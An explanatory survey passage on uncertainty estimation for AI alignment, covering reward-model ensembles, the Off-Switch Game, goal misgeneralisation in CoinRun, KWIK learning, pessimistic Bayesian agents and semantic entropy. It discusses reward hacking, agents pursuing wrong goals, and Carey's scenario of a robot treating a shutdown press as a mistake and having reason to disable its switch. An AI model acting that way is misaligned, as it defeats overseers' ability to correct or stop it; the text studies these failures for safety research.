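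They first checked whether reward models recognise unfamiliar material. Ordinary chat was the familiar domain, and the unfamiliar sets were two of mathematical problems and one each of legal questions, Chinese text and Japanese text. An ensemble of five reward models gave about the same uncertainty in every domain, which agrees with Gleave and Irving's finding for ensembles built on one pretrained model. The new reward model was less certain about the unfamiliar sets than about chat. In RLHF, the win rate of a language model trained with an ordinary reward model peaked at around step 600 and then fell. With the new reward model and a penalty for uncertainty, the win rate rose for longer and peaked higher before falling.

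In a second test, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the human preferences in the training data. Uncertainty rose until about half the labels were reversed, as it should, because half-reversed labels contain no information. Beyond that point it fell again, as the model became more confident in the opposite of what people had preferred. They count this as a success, and the uncertainty does measure noise in the labels, but the result also means that consistently wrong labels lead to a confident reward model.

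Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, observe that ten reward models with identical settings and data give quite different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. They therefore penalise drifting from the original model more heavily for answers whose scores have a high variance. In a toy problem with three possible answers, optimising the estimated rewards did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, and taking the variance into account cut this to 0.15%. They also trained language models eighty times with each method, and the outcomes varied less with theirs.

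They prove that their method is no more likely than the ordinary one to leave the language model worse than it started. The proof assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus noise with an average of zero, which rules out shared bias. In their theory, the best policy multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the ratio of its reward to that reward's variance. This ratio is 3.0/0.004 = 750 for the padded answer and 2.0/0.08 = 25 for the good one, so the method would favour the padded answer even more strongly than an ordinary reward model does.

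Bayesian treatment does not imply caution either. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number should replace the score when the reward $r$ is uncertain. A standard Bayesian view of reinforcement learning treats the chance that an answer is "optimal" as proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, with the same $\beta$ as in the penalty for drifting. Averaging this chance over the possible rewards gives

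$$\tilde{r}_{\text{Bayes}}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

The exponential gives high possible rewards more weight than low ones, so uncertainty raises the score. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 4 and $\beta$ is 1, the score is 3.33, while an answer with a certain reward of 2 scores 2. For a normally distributed reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. A developer who used this method to guard against reward hacking would be rewarding the language model for finding answers where the reward model is most uncertain.

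Hahami and colleagues get caution by adding an imaginary adversary, who may change the distribution of rewards to make things worse but pays a cost for moving far from it. The formula is then

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{cautious}}=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 4 now counts as 0.67. Both usual rules are special cases of the formula. As $\beta$ goes to zero, it gives the lowest score in the ensemble, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, it gives the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda=1/2\beta$. When they don't, the variance rule can penalize an answer too heavily. It gave the gibberish in the table −2.81, although no member scored it below 0.5. The exact formula with $\beta=1$ gives 1.06, which still puts the gibberish below the good answer. Estimates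 from five members are also rough, with a relative error of about 71% in the variance alone.

Hahami and colleagues note that the formula depends on the distribution that goes into it. They offer a theory but no experiments, and they require the variance to track real epistemic uncertainty, which Gleave and Irving's ensembles did not do well enough.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why more members do not cure a shared bias. In the simplest version of their argument, the error of member $j$ on an answer is $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ members and $u_j$ is its own. If these parts are independent, then

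$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the error of the mean score and $D$ is the variance between the members. The common part appears in the error and is missing from the disagreement. Take five members with $\mathrm{Var}(c)=1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=0.1$. The mean has an error variance of 1.02 and the disagreement is 0.08. With $\mathrm{Var}(c)=0$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u)=1$, the error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement 0.8. The ensemble whose members disagree ten times as much is about five times as accurate. Raising the first ensemble to a hundred members reduces its error variance only from 1.02 to 1.001.

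They also prove that nobody can find the common part from the scores alone. If you add any amount $h$ to the true quality of an answer and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores stay the same. The scores could therefore be identical whether padded answers are good or every member overrates them. To tell which is true, a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct. If there is only one noisy check, its noise looks exactly like an error shared by all the members. Afrin and Shihab show that two checks with independent errors can remove this effect.

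### Uncertainty about the objective

All of these methods estimate uncertainty about which answer a rater would choose, but developers care about what people want. Gleave and Irving recall an earlier attempt to train a summariser, for which researchers collected 60,000 comparisons. The resulting model copied the opening sentences of the article. The researchers blamed raters who were short of time and preferred copied sentences because they could quickly tell these were accurate. A reward model that predicted this preference would have been right about the raters. More labels from the same raters would have reduced its epistemic uncertainty, even though copying was not what people wanted from a summary.

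A system could instead be uncertain about the objective, and treat what people do as evidence about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley studied the consequences in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, $U$, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. A person who knows $U$ and chooses rationally allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ to the robot, and

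$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, which is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting for a person's decision has an expected value of 6, because the person will prevent the bad case. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone, without anyone having to program it to obey. A robot that was certain the action had a positive value would gain nothing by waiting.

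The cautious rules used with a reward-model ensemble make a system avoid what it is uncertain about, whereas the robot's uncertainty in the game gives it an incentive to let someone else decide.

The incentive weakens when people make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong instruction with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6-10e$ in the example, so the robot should wait only if $e$ is below 40%. If the robot learns more and becomes 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting $9.9-10e$, so it should wait only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out this balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. They also note that a robot that is too uncertain about what people want is of little use to them.

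Ryan Carey, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this kind of uncertainty does not guarantee deference. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's objective without being told what it is. The robot's incentive to obey depends on whether its designers gave it a sound list of possible objectives and sensible probabilities for them. Carey constructed scenarios in which a mistake in either removes the incentive to follow a shutdown command.

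Suppose instead that the designers in the example forgot about some kind of harm, so the robot considers only two possible values for acting, +10 and +2, each with probability one half. The true value is −50. Acting looks good under both hypotheses and has an expected value of 6. If the robot allows for a 1% chance that the person will switch it off by mistake, waiting has an expected value of 5.94, so it acts. If the person reaches the switch first, neither hypothesis gives them a reason to press it, so Bayes' theorem leaves the probabilities at one half each and the robot treats the press as a mistake. It would therefore have a reason to disable the switch if it could.

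As with the reward models and the padded answer, the hypotheses all share the same error, and their disagreement about other things does not reveal it. Supporters can reply that designers should include a wider range of objectives, since a robot that gave even a modest probability to −50 would wait. But the designers would have to think of the harm first, or find a prior broad enough to cover harms they had not thought of. Carey thinks it is important to look for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, so that safety does not depend on the whole prior and reward function being right. He also found that simple ways of building such a guarantee into a system that learns people's values have their own difficulties.

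## Goals that fit the training data but are wrong

Even if the right objective is among those a system could learn, the training examples may fit several objectives equally well. In 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies risks from advanced AI, called for systems that notice this ambiguity and consult a person. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues called this problem "inductive ambiguity identification" and listed it first among the eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

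### The tank parable

Taylor and colleagues illustrate the problem with a parable. The US Army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does so well with so few photographs that the researchers become suspicious. They discover that all the Soviet pictures were taken on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network has learned to recognise brightness. The story may never have happened. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment, tells a version about photographs with and without tanks and calls it an old fable. Taylor and colleagues add a case they heard from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that identified bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The staff had prepared the slides for different bugs on different days, and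 the classifier was using the size of the bubbles to tell them apart.

Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and query the user. Ordinary neural networks don't do this because they are overconfident, and Taylor and colleagues credited Gal and Ghahramani's dropout paper with recent progress on the problem. But they doubted that a Bayesian classifier would always detect the ambiguity. It would need "the right variables", such as one for how much the light level matters, and they thought these were hard to get in practice.

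Suppose a classifier's raw score for "Soviet" is $a\times\text{brightness}+b\times\text{shape}$, and both features are +1 in every Soviet training picture and −1 in every American one. The training pictures constrain the sum $a+b$ but not how it divides between $a$ and $b$. If the sum is 6, $a$ could be 6 and $b$ zero, or the other way round. An American tank on a sunny day scores $a-b$, which is 6 in the first case and −6 in the second. Averaging the probabilities from the two cases gives about a 50% chance that the tank is Soviet, so the classifier should ask a person. A classifier with no feature for shape has only $a$, so it scores the same picture at 6 and reports a 99.8% probability that the tank is Soviet.

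Taylor and colleagues also considered conformal prediction, which can be set to output groups of labels that include the right one about 95% of the time. They thought this insufficient where even one error could do great harm, much as good calibration on average does not prevent rare disasters. The 95% guarantee also requires new examples to be like the old ones, so it would no longer hold if the Soviets learned about the classifier and started disguising their tanks.

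### Answering only when the hypotheses agree

Taylor and colleagues were more interested in a framework that Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh had proposed in 2008, called KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning. Jessica Taylor explained it as a game in a 2016 talk, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses $H$, one of which, $h^*$, is the truth. In each round it receives an input $x_i$ and has two options:

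- It can state an answer $\hat{y}_i$. If $|\hat{y}_i-h^*(x_i)|>\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, it loses the game.
- It can output the symbol ⊥, meaning "I don't know", and a person then supplies the label.

The learner has to avoid losing while using ⊥ only a limited number of times. It keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far, answers when they agree to within $\varepsilon$, and uses ⊥ to ask for the label when they don't. With ten hypotheses and noise-free labels, it asks at most nine times, because the hypotheses disagree each time it asks and the label eliminates at least one. In the tank example, "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness" give different labels for a sunny picture of an American tank, so the learner asks.

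Unlike calibration and conformal prediction, KWIK learning doesn't require new inputs to resemble old ones. Even if someone chose the inputs maliciously, the learner would still ask whenever the surviving hypotheses disagreed. But it assumes that the truth is in $H$. If the user wants to identify tanks under Soviet command, both hypotheses are wrong. On a sunny day, both label a captured Soviet tank with an American crew as Soviet, so the learner gives the wrong answer without asking. Taylor thought the assumption unrealistic, since "your hypotheses need to fit in your head" and the universe doesn't. One version allows for the truth not being in $H$, but the number of labels it requires can grow exponentially with the number of features. If each extra feature doubles the number, thirty features require about a billion labels.

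Efficient KWIK algorithms also exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as a small finite list or linear functions of a few features, and neural networks are neither. And the learner must come up with the competing hypothesis. Arbital describes a program that learns brightness first and then asks the user about borderline cases, which are random patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The user says that none of them are tanks, and the program concludes that only very sunny images contain tanks. Arbital suggests blocking the concept already learned and checking whether a different one also fits the data, an idea that machine learning researchers later turned into algorithms.

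MIRI did not expect any of this to be enough for a highly capable system. In *New paper*, the announcement of its agenda, it called ambiguity identification "probably too mild a restriction on its own".

### The coin at the end of the level

The tank network misclassified pictures, but an agent with the same problem also acts, and it may act skilfully. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of it in trained agents. Lauro Langosco and David Krueger were at Cambridge, and their co-authors were at Edinburgh, Tübingen and DeepMind. The paper appeared at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference.

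Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as going to the coin in every training level.

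Langosco and colleagues built three similar tests:

| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow diagonal line | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 runs) |
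| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though only chests brought a reward |

The reward was correct in all four games, as it was for the delivery robot and its red doors. An agent that hacks its reward scores well on it, whereas these agents scored badly in the test. The gem example also shows that the designers may not have decided what they want. Training on yellow lines can't determine whether an agent should prefer yellow things or lines.

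To separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through the game. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward $R$, and the other treats it as a "device" $d$, a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior for each reward or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. They tested this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was above 0.999 for one that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.067 for one that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments,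 and that useful priors over goals are hard to define.

The rate at which the CoinRun agent reaches the coin is a poor measure of its goal, because the coin is often on its path anyway. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It reached the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved right, with some jumps, reached it in 55.50%. The researchers think the agent's small advantage comes from avoiding monsters and lava.

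### When disagreement would reveal the wrong goal

An ideal Bayesian learner would keep both hypotheses about CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the coin". Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{p(\text{right}|D)}{p(\text{coin}|D)}=\frac{p(D|\text{right})}{p(D|\text{coin})}\times\frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{coin})}$$

Both hypotheses predict the training data equally well, so the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds after 100,000 levels are the same as before training. If the prior favours "go right" by 99 to 1, perhaps because it is simpler, the posterior does too. When the coin is behind the character, the two hypotheses imply opposite directions, and the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.056 nats out of a possible 0.69. A sufficiently cautious agent would ask, but one with a threshold of 0.1 would run on to the wall. More levels of the same kind would not change the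 figure, because this sort of uncertainty falls only when the data include a level in which the two goals require different actions.

The practical methods may not detect even this much. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in every game across several training runs with different random starts. If each run had a 2% chance of producing an agent that seeks the coin, an ensemble of five would contain at least one such agent less than 10% of the time. Otherwise, all five would run past the coin and their disagreement would be low, just as a reward ensemble agrees when all its members have learned the same bias. Dropout networks are even less likely to differ here.

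Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that an agent's uncertainty would instead appear at the end of the level. Their training method uses an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic gave the highest value to the position just before it. So the two networks had learned different wrong goals. A warning based on their disagreement would have come at the wall, long after the coin.

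Disagreement between models also predicts error less well in unfamiliar situations outside CoinRun. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examines five separately trained copies of a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions. The rank correlation between the copies' disagreement and their actual error was 0.678 in situations typical of an agent carrying out its task, but 0.027 in situations from random behaviour. Combining disagreement with a score for how close a situation is to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone, which supports the distance-based approach to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

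A developer can do more by changing the data. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers repeated the experiment but varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere. But in the maze game, an agent trained with the cheese in various places near the top right corner kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. In both games, the developers knew which feature to vary because they had designed the ambiguity.

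Part of the problem is that training maximises average reward. Suppose that one training level in 1,000 has the coin in the middle, and an agent that always runs right misses it there. The agent still gets 99.9% of the possible reward, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may leave its goal uncorrected. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising regret in the worst level instead, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's. In the example, the agent's regret in the worst level is 100%, however rare that level is. The researchers prove that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it achieves the minimax objective. In grid-world experiments, current methods based on regret were more robust than standard training, though they didn't always find the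 minimax solution. The method can't help if the training program can't generate any level that separates the two goals, because the agent that runs right then has zero regret.

### Asking for help

When disagreement fails, asking for help might still prevent the harm. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, mostly from Berkeley, tested this in CoinRun for *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained a "weak" agent with the coin always on the right and an "expert" agent with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and at any step it could ask the expert to choose the action.

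They first used the weak agent's own uncertainty. The agent chooses actions with a softmax, so they could measure the top score, the score of the chosen action, and the entropy. It asked for help when the measure passed a threshold taken from its training levels. All five versions did better than an agent without help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked when it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level, even though the coin's position was the only thing that had changed.

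Trinh and colleagues therefore tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns the smallest sphere enclosing the features of familiar inputs and flags anything far from its centre. It worked better than the weak agent's uncertainty when applied to the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when applied to the raw image. Asking for help at random moments beat every method based on the agent's uncertainty and did about as well as the detector. The researchers suspect that random asking gets help earlier, before the agent has run past the coin.

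Trinh and colleagues also trained two strategies for asking for help directly on the test levels, which a real developer could not do, to see how much better asking could be. Both far outperformed everything else, including the expert playing alone. The one given the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps with the coin visible and never without it. The one given only the weak agent's internal features asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where a jump is risky and where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, no uncertainty measure computed from those features could have detected that the coin had moved. The tank classifier that has no feature for shape has the same problem.

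*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up covering many more games and robot tasks, compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert across 19 environments. It subtracted a penalty from the reward for each request. No method came first in more than 3 environments. Asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and simple scores based on the agent's output beat the Deep SVDD detector in 10. The study doesn't show how these methods perform when the agent has learned the wrong goal, because its version of CoinRun changes the difficulty of the levels and not the position of the coin.

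Expert help improved the weak agent's results in CoinRun, but an operator who can get only a little of it would need a better signal than the agent's uncertainty for when to ask.

### Training models to disagree

Separately trained models tend to take the same shortcut, but a developer can train them to differ. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee et al. first train several hypotheses that all fit the labelled data but make different predictions on unlabelled examples from the new setting. They then choose among them with a little extra information, such as a few labels. In the tank example, the unlabelled photographs would include sunny American tanks and cloudy Soviet ones. Two hypotheses that both relied on brightness would agree on all of these photographs. Training penalises that agreement, so one of them has to use something else. A single label for a sunny American tank then rules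 out the hypothesis that relies on brightness.

*Agree to Disagree* (2022) takes a similar approach and describes its aim as covering the space of possible solutions. A single model may be far from the right rule, but a deliberately varied collection is more likely to contain one that is close. KWIK learning has to start with a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and these methods try to build such a list for neural networks.

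Training a diverse ensemble can fail to produce a model that uses the right feature. Photos of Soviet and American tanks might differ in their background trees as well as their brightness, and a second model could fit the training data and differ from the first by using the trees. The results also depend on the unlabelled examples, since a set without any cloudy Soviet tanks gives the models little reason to separate shape from brightness. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that methods of this kind are highly sensitive to the distribution of those examples. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, add that the existing approach takes a lot of computation, and mention that diverse ensembles can also be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

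Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, founded Aligned AI in Oxford to work on "concept extrapolation", which means safely extending the concepts a system learned in training to new situations. Armstrong and colleagues applied the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) to CoinRun. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, moving mainly right and recording images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward during this exploration. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for reaching the coin.

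The agent could then get one bit of information by showing a person a typical picture for each candidate reward and asking which was correct. After a further 100,000 training steps with the chosen reward, it reached the coin in 71.70% of the 50,000 test levels. A "prudent" version, which asked nobody and maximised the average of the two rewards, reached it in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues call the 71.70% result more than a fourfold improvement over the standard agent, because it beat a program that always moves right by 16.2 percentage points, while the standard agent beat that program by 3.6. The difference in success rate between the two agents was 12.6 points.

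The paper's claim to solve CoinRun is too strong. The paper gives one figure for each agent, without showing how much results vary between training runs. ACE was proprietary, so other researchers could not repeat the experiment from the description. The agent also trained on the changed levels, whereas Langosco and colleagues gave theirs no chance to adapt. Still, the agent identified the right question to ask, which none of Trinh's uncertainty measures did. Some behaviour, such as turning back at the wall to collect a coin it had passed, also suggests that its goal had changed.

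Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, including academic co-authors, later published work under the same name in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025). They distinguish incomplete shortcuts, where a few training examples break the pattern, from complete ones, where none do. Most earlier research on shortcuts used those exceptions. With a complete shortcut, as in the original CoinRun, the training data do not determine the right answer, so their method learns a set of concepts instead of one.

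### Bayesian guarantees

The methods so far offer no guarantee that the system will ask before it does something terrible. Several proposals start from the Bayesian average and aim to provide that guarantee. In his 2023 talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio describes a robot in front of two doors. Two theories fit its data equally well. According to one, people die if it goes left and it gets cake if it goes right. According to the other, it gets cake if it goes left and nothing happens if it goes right. A robot that acts on one theory at random has a 25% chance of killing people, since half the time it chooses the theory that recommends the left door, and that theory is wrong half the time. A robot that takes both theories into account goes right, because neither theory predicts deaths there.

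Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, and Marcus Hutter had built an agent on this principle in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent has a large set of world-models, each of which predicts what will happen and what reward will follow. It takes the most probable models until their combined posterior probability reaches a level $\beta$, and then chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case among them:

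$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in M_\beta} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here $M_\beta$ is the chosen set of models and $V_\nu^\pi$ the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. A higher $\beta$ admits more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability at least $1-\delta$, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. The designers do not need to list the events they fear. If nobody has ever released a certain gas, no observation contradicts a model in which releasing it ends all future reward. That model keeps its posterior weight, and with a large enough $\beta$ it stays in the set of models the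 agent considers, so any plan to release the gas has a terrible worst case.

The proof requires the set of models to include the true one and pessimistic models of this kind. Its guarantee covers only new events, whether or not they are harmful. The first cure for a disease and a harmless new recipe would both be covered, but a harm that has happened before would not. The guarantee would not apply to running past a coin in CoinRun, since that is not a new event. The same pessimism might still help there if the agent's models included both possible rewards, because the cautious plan would be to touch the wall and then go back for the coin.

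In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda gave up trying to outperform the mentor and asked only how to copy one safely. The imitator has a set of models of the mentor and keeps those with enough posterior probability. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the mentor to act with whatever probability is left over:

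$$q=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}\pi'(a)$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of remaining models and $q$ the chance of asking. Suppose one model says that the mentor runs to coins and another that the mentor runs right. In an ordinary level, both give a 90% chance of going right and 10% of going left. The lowest probabilities add up to 1, so the imitator never asks. With the coin on the left, the first model gives 90% to left and 10% to right, and the second gives the reverse. The lowest probabilities are 10% and 10%, so the imitator asks 80% of the time.

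If the true model of the mentor stays in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use this to prove that if an event would be unlikely with the mentor acting throughout, its probability is bounded when the imitator acts. The imitator's questions to the mentor also become rare over time. The environment never has to restart, which matters because a real disaster can't be undone. The result assumes that the set of models includes the mentor, that the mentor is available to answer, and that the mentor would avoid the disaster. The imitator also can't be much better than the mentor.

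The third proposal puts a guard in front of an agent that may not be Bayesian at all. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and others, asks how likely it is that an action $x_t$ causes harm ($H_t=1$) according to the true theory $\tau^*$, when nobody knows which theory is true. The argument begins with the true theory's posterior probability. Evidence can mislead, but the chance that it ever reduces this probability to less than a fraction $\delta$ of its prior value $P(i^*)$ is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, then, the following holds at every time $t$ and for every action:

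$$P(H_t=1\,|\,Z_{1:t},\tau^*,x_t)\;\le\;\sup_i\frac{P(i\,|\,Z_{1:t})\,P(H_t=1\,|\,Z_{1:t},\tau_i,x_t)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}$$

where $Z_{1:t}$ is the data so far and $i$ runs over the theories. The bound uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm.

For example, suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, so the denominator is 0.0005. If the largest product is 0.000005, the chance of harm is at most 1%, and the guard might allow the action. If some theory with a posterior of 0.1% predicts harm with certainty, the bound is 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, and a cautious guard would refuse. In the talk, Bengio had suggested refusing an action when the average probability of harm across the theories exceeds a threshold. In the second case, that average could be as low as 0.1%, and a guard with a 1% threshold would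 then allow the action.

The guard becomes too cautious when there are many theories. With a million equally plausible theories, each has a prior of one in a million, and the denominator falls to 0.00000005. The bound is then useless if any theory with a posterior above that number predicts certain harm. Shortening the list makes the guard more permissive but makes the list more likely to omit the true theory, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Designers also have to guess $P(i^*)$, since they don't know which theory is true, and define "harm" well enough for every theory to predict it. A guard that overlooked a kind of harm would have the same fault as Carey's robot, whose list of objectives omitted the real damage.

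Like KWIK learning, all three guarantees require the truth to be somewhere in the set of hypotheses. But they let the system act before all the hypotheses agree, which KWIK does not, provided the dissenting ones are improbable enough. Taylor was already working in this direction in 2016. She assumed only that the system's prior $Q$ gives each possibility at least $1/k$ of the probability that the true prior $P$ gives it, and reported early signs that such a system could do well while avoiding catastrophe in some settings.

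None of the three is close to use in a large AI system. Cohen and Hutter's agent is idealised and considers its world-models without regard to computing time. Bengio's approach, like a Bayesian neural network, needs an intractable average over a posterior. In the talk, he explained that sampling methods, which move by small random steps, can take practically forever to get from one cluster of good theories to another. His group was training neural networks to guess where undiscovered clusters might be. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that explains and predicts without acting as an agent.

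In their *Position* paper of May 2026, on AI systems built from several language models and tools, Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues write that language models with a full posterior distribution over their weights are still "out of reach in realistic systems". They propose leaving the language models unchanged and adding a small Bayesian controller that chooses which model or tool to use and when to stop or ask a person. For a program-writing assistant, the controller might track only the probability that the code passes its tests. This is feasible because there are so few possibilities to track, but the designers have to choose them. If the tests check the wrong thing, the controller can assign a probability near 1 to the code passing, and that estimate won't include any uncertainty about whether the code does what the user wanted.

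## False and deceptive statements by language models

Nobody can compute a posterior over the weights of a large language model, so researchers have to estimate its uncertainty in other ways. From 2023, Gal's group at Oxford asked a model the same question several times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. This method detects many false statements, but it misses falsehoods that the model repeats every time, either by mistake or because its training favoured them.

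### Many wordings for one meaning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) explain why the entropy of these probabilities is a misleading measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If you count these as three answers, their entropy is 0.94 nats, the same as if the model had given those probabilities to Paris, Rome and London. If you combine the two answers that mean Paris, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33 nats.

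Classifiers don't have this problem, because a picture labelled "beagle" is not also labelled "poodle". Length adds another distortion. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a fifty-token answer 0.005, although the long answer may be no more doubtful. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens, but Kuhn and his co-authors note that this has little theoretical justification.

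Kuhn and colleagues considered older methods of estimating uncertainty impractical for large language models. They say that training several models for an ensemble is often prohibitively expensive, and that the newest models are too large for efficient approximate Bayesian inference, which includes Monte Carlo dropout. So they wanted a method that works on a single existing model without changing it.

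### Measuring entropy over meanings

Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from the model, typically ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

For the second step, a smaller language model judges whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. "It opened on 1 October 1998" entails "It opened in 1998", but not the other way round, so these go in separate groups. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar checked 300 of these judgements by hand and found 92.7% correct on one data set and 95.5% on the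 other.

The third step uses the formula

$$SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c|x)\log p(c|x)$$

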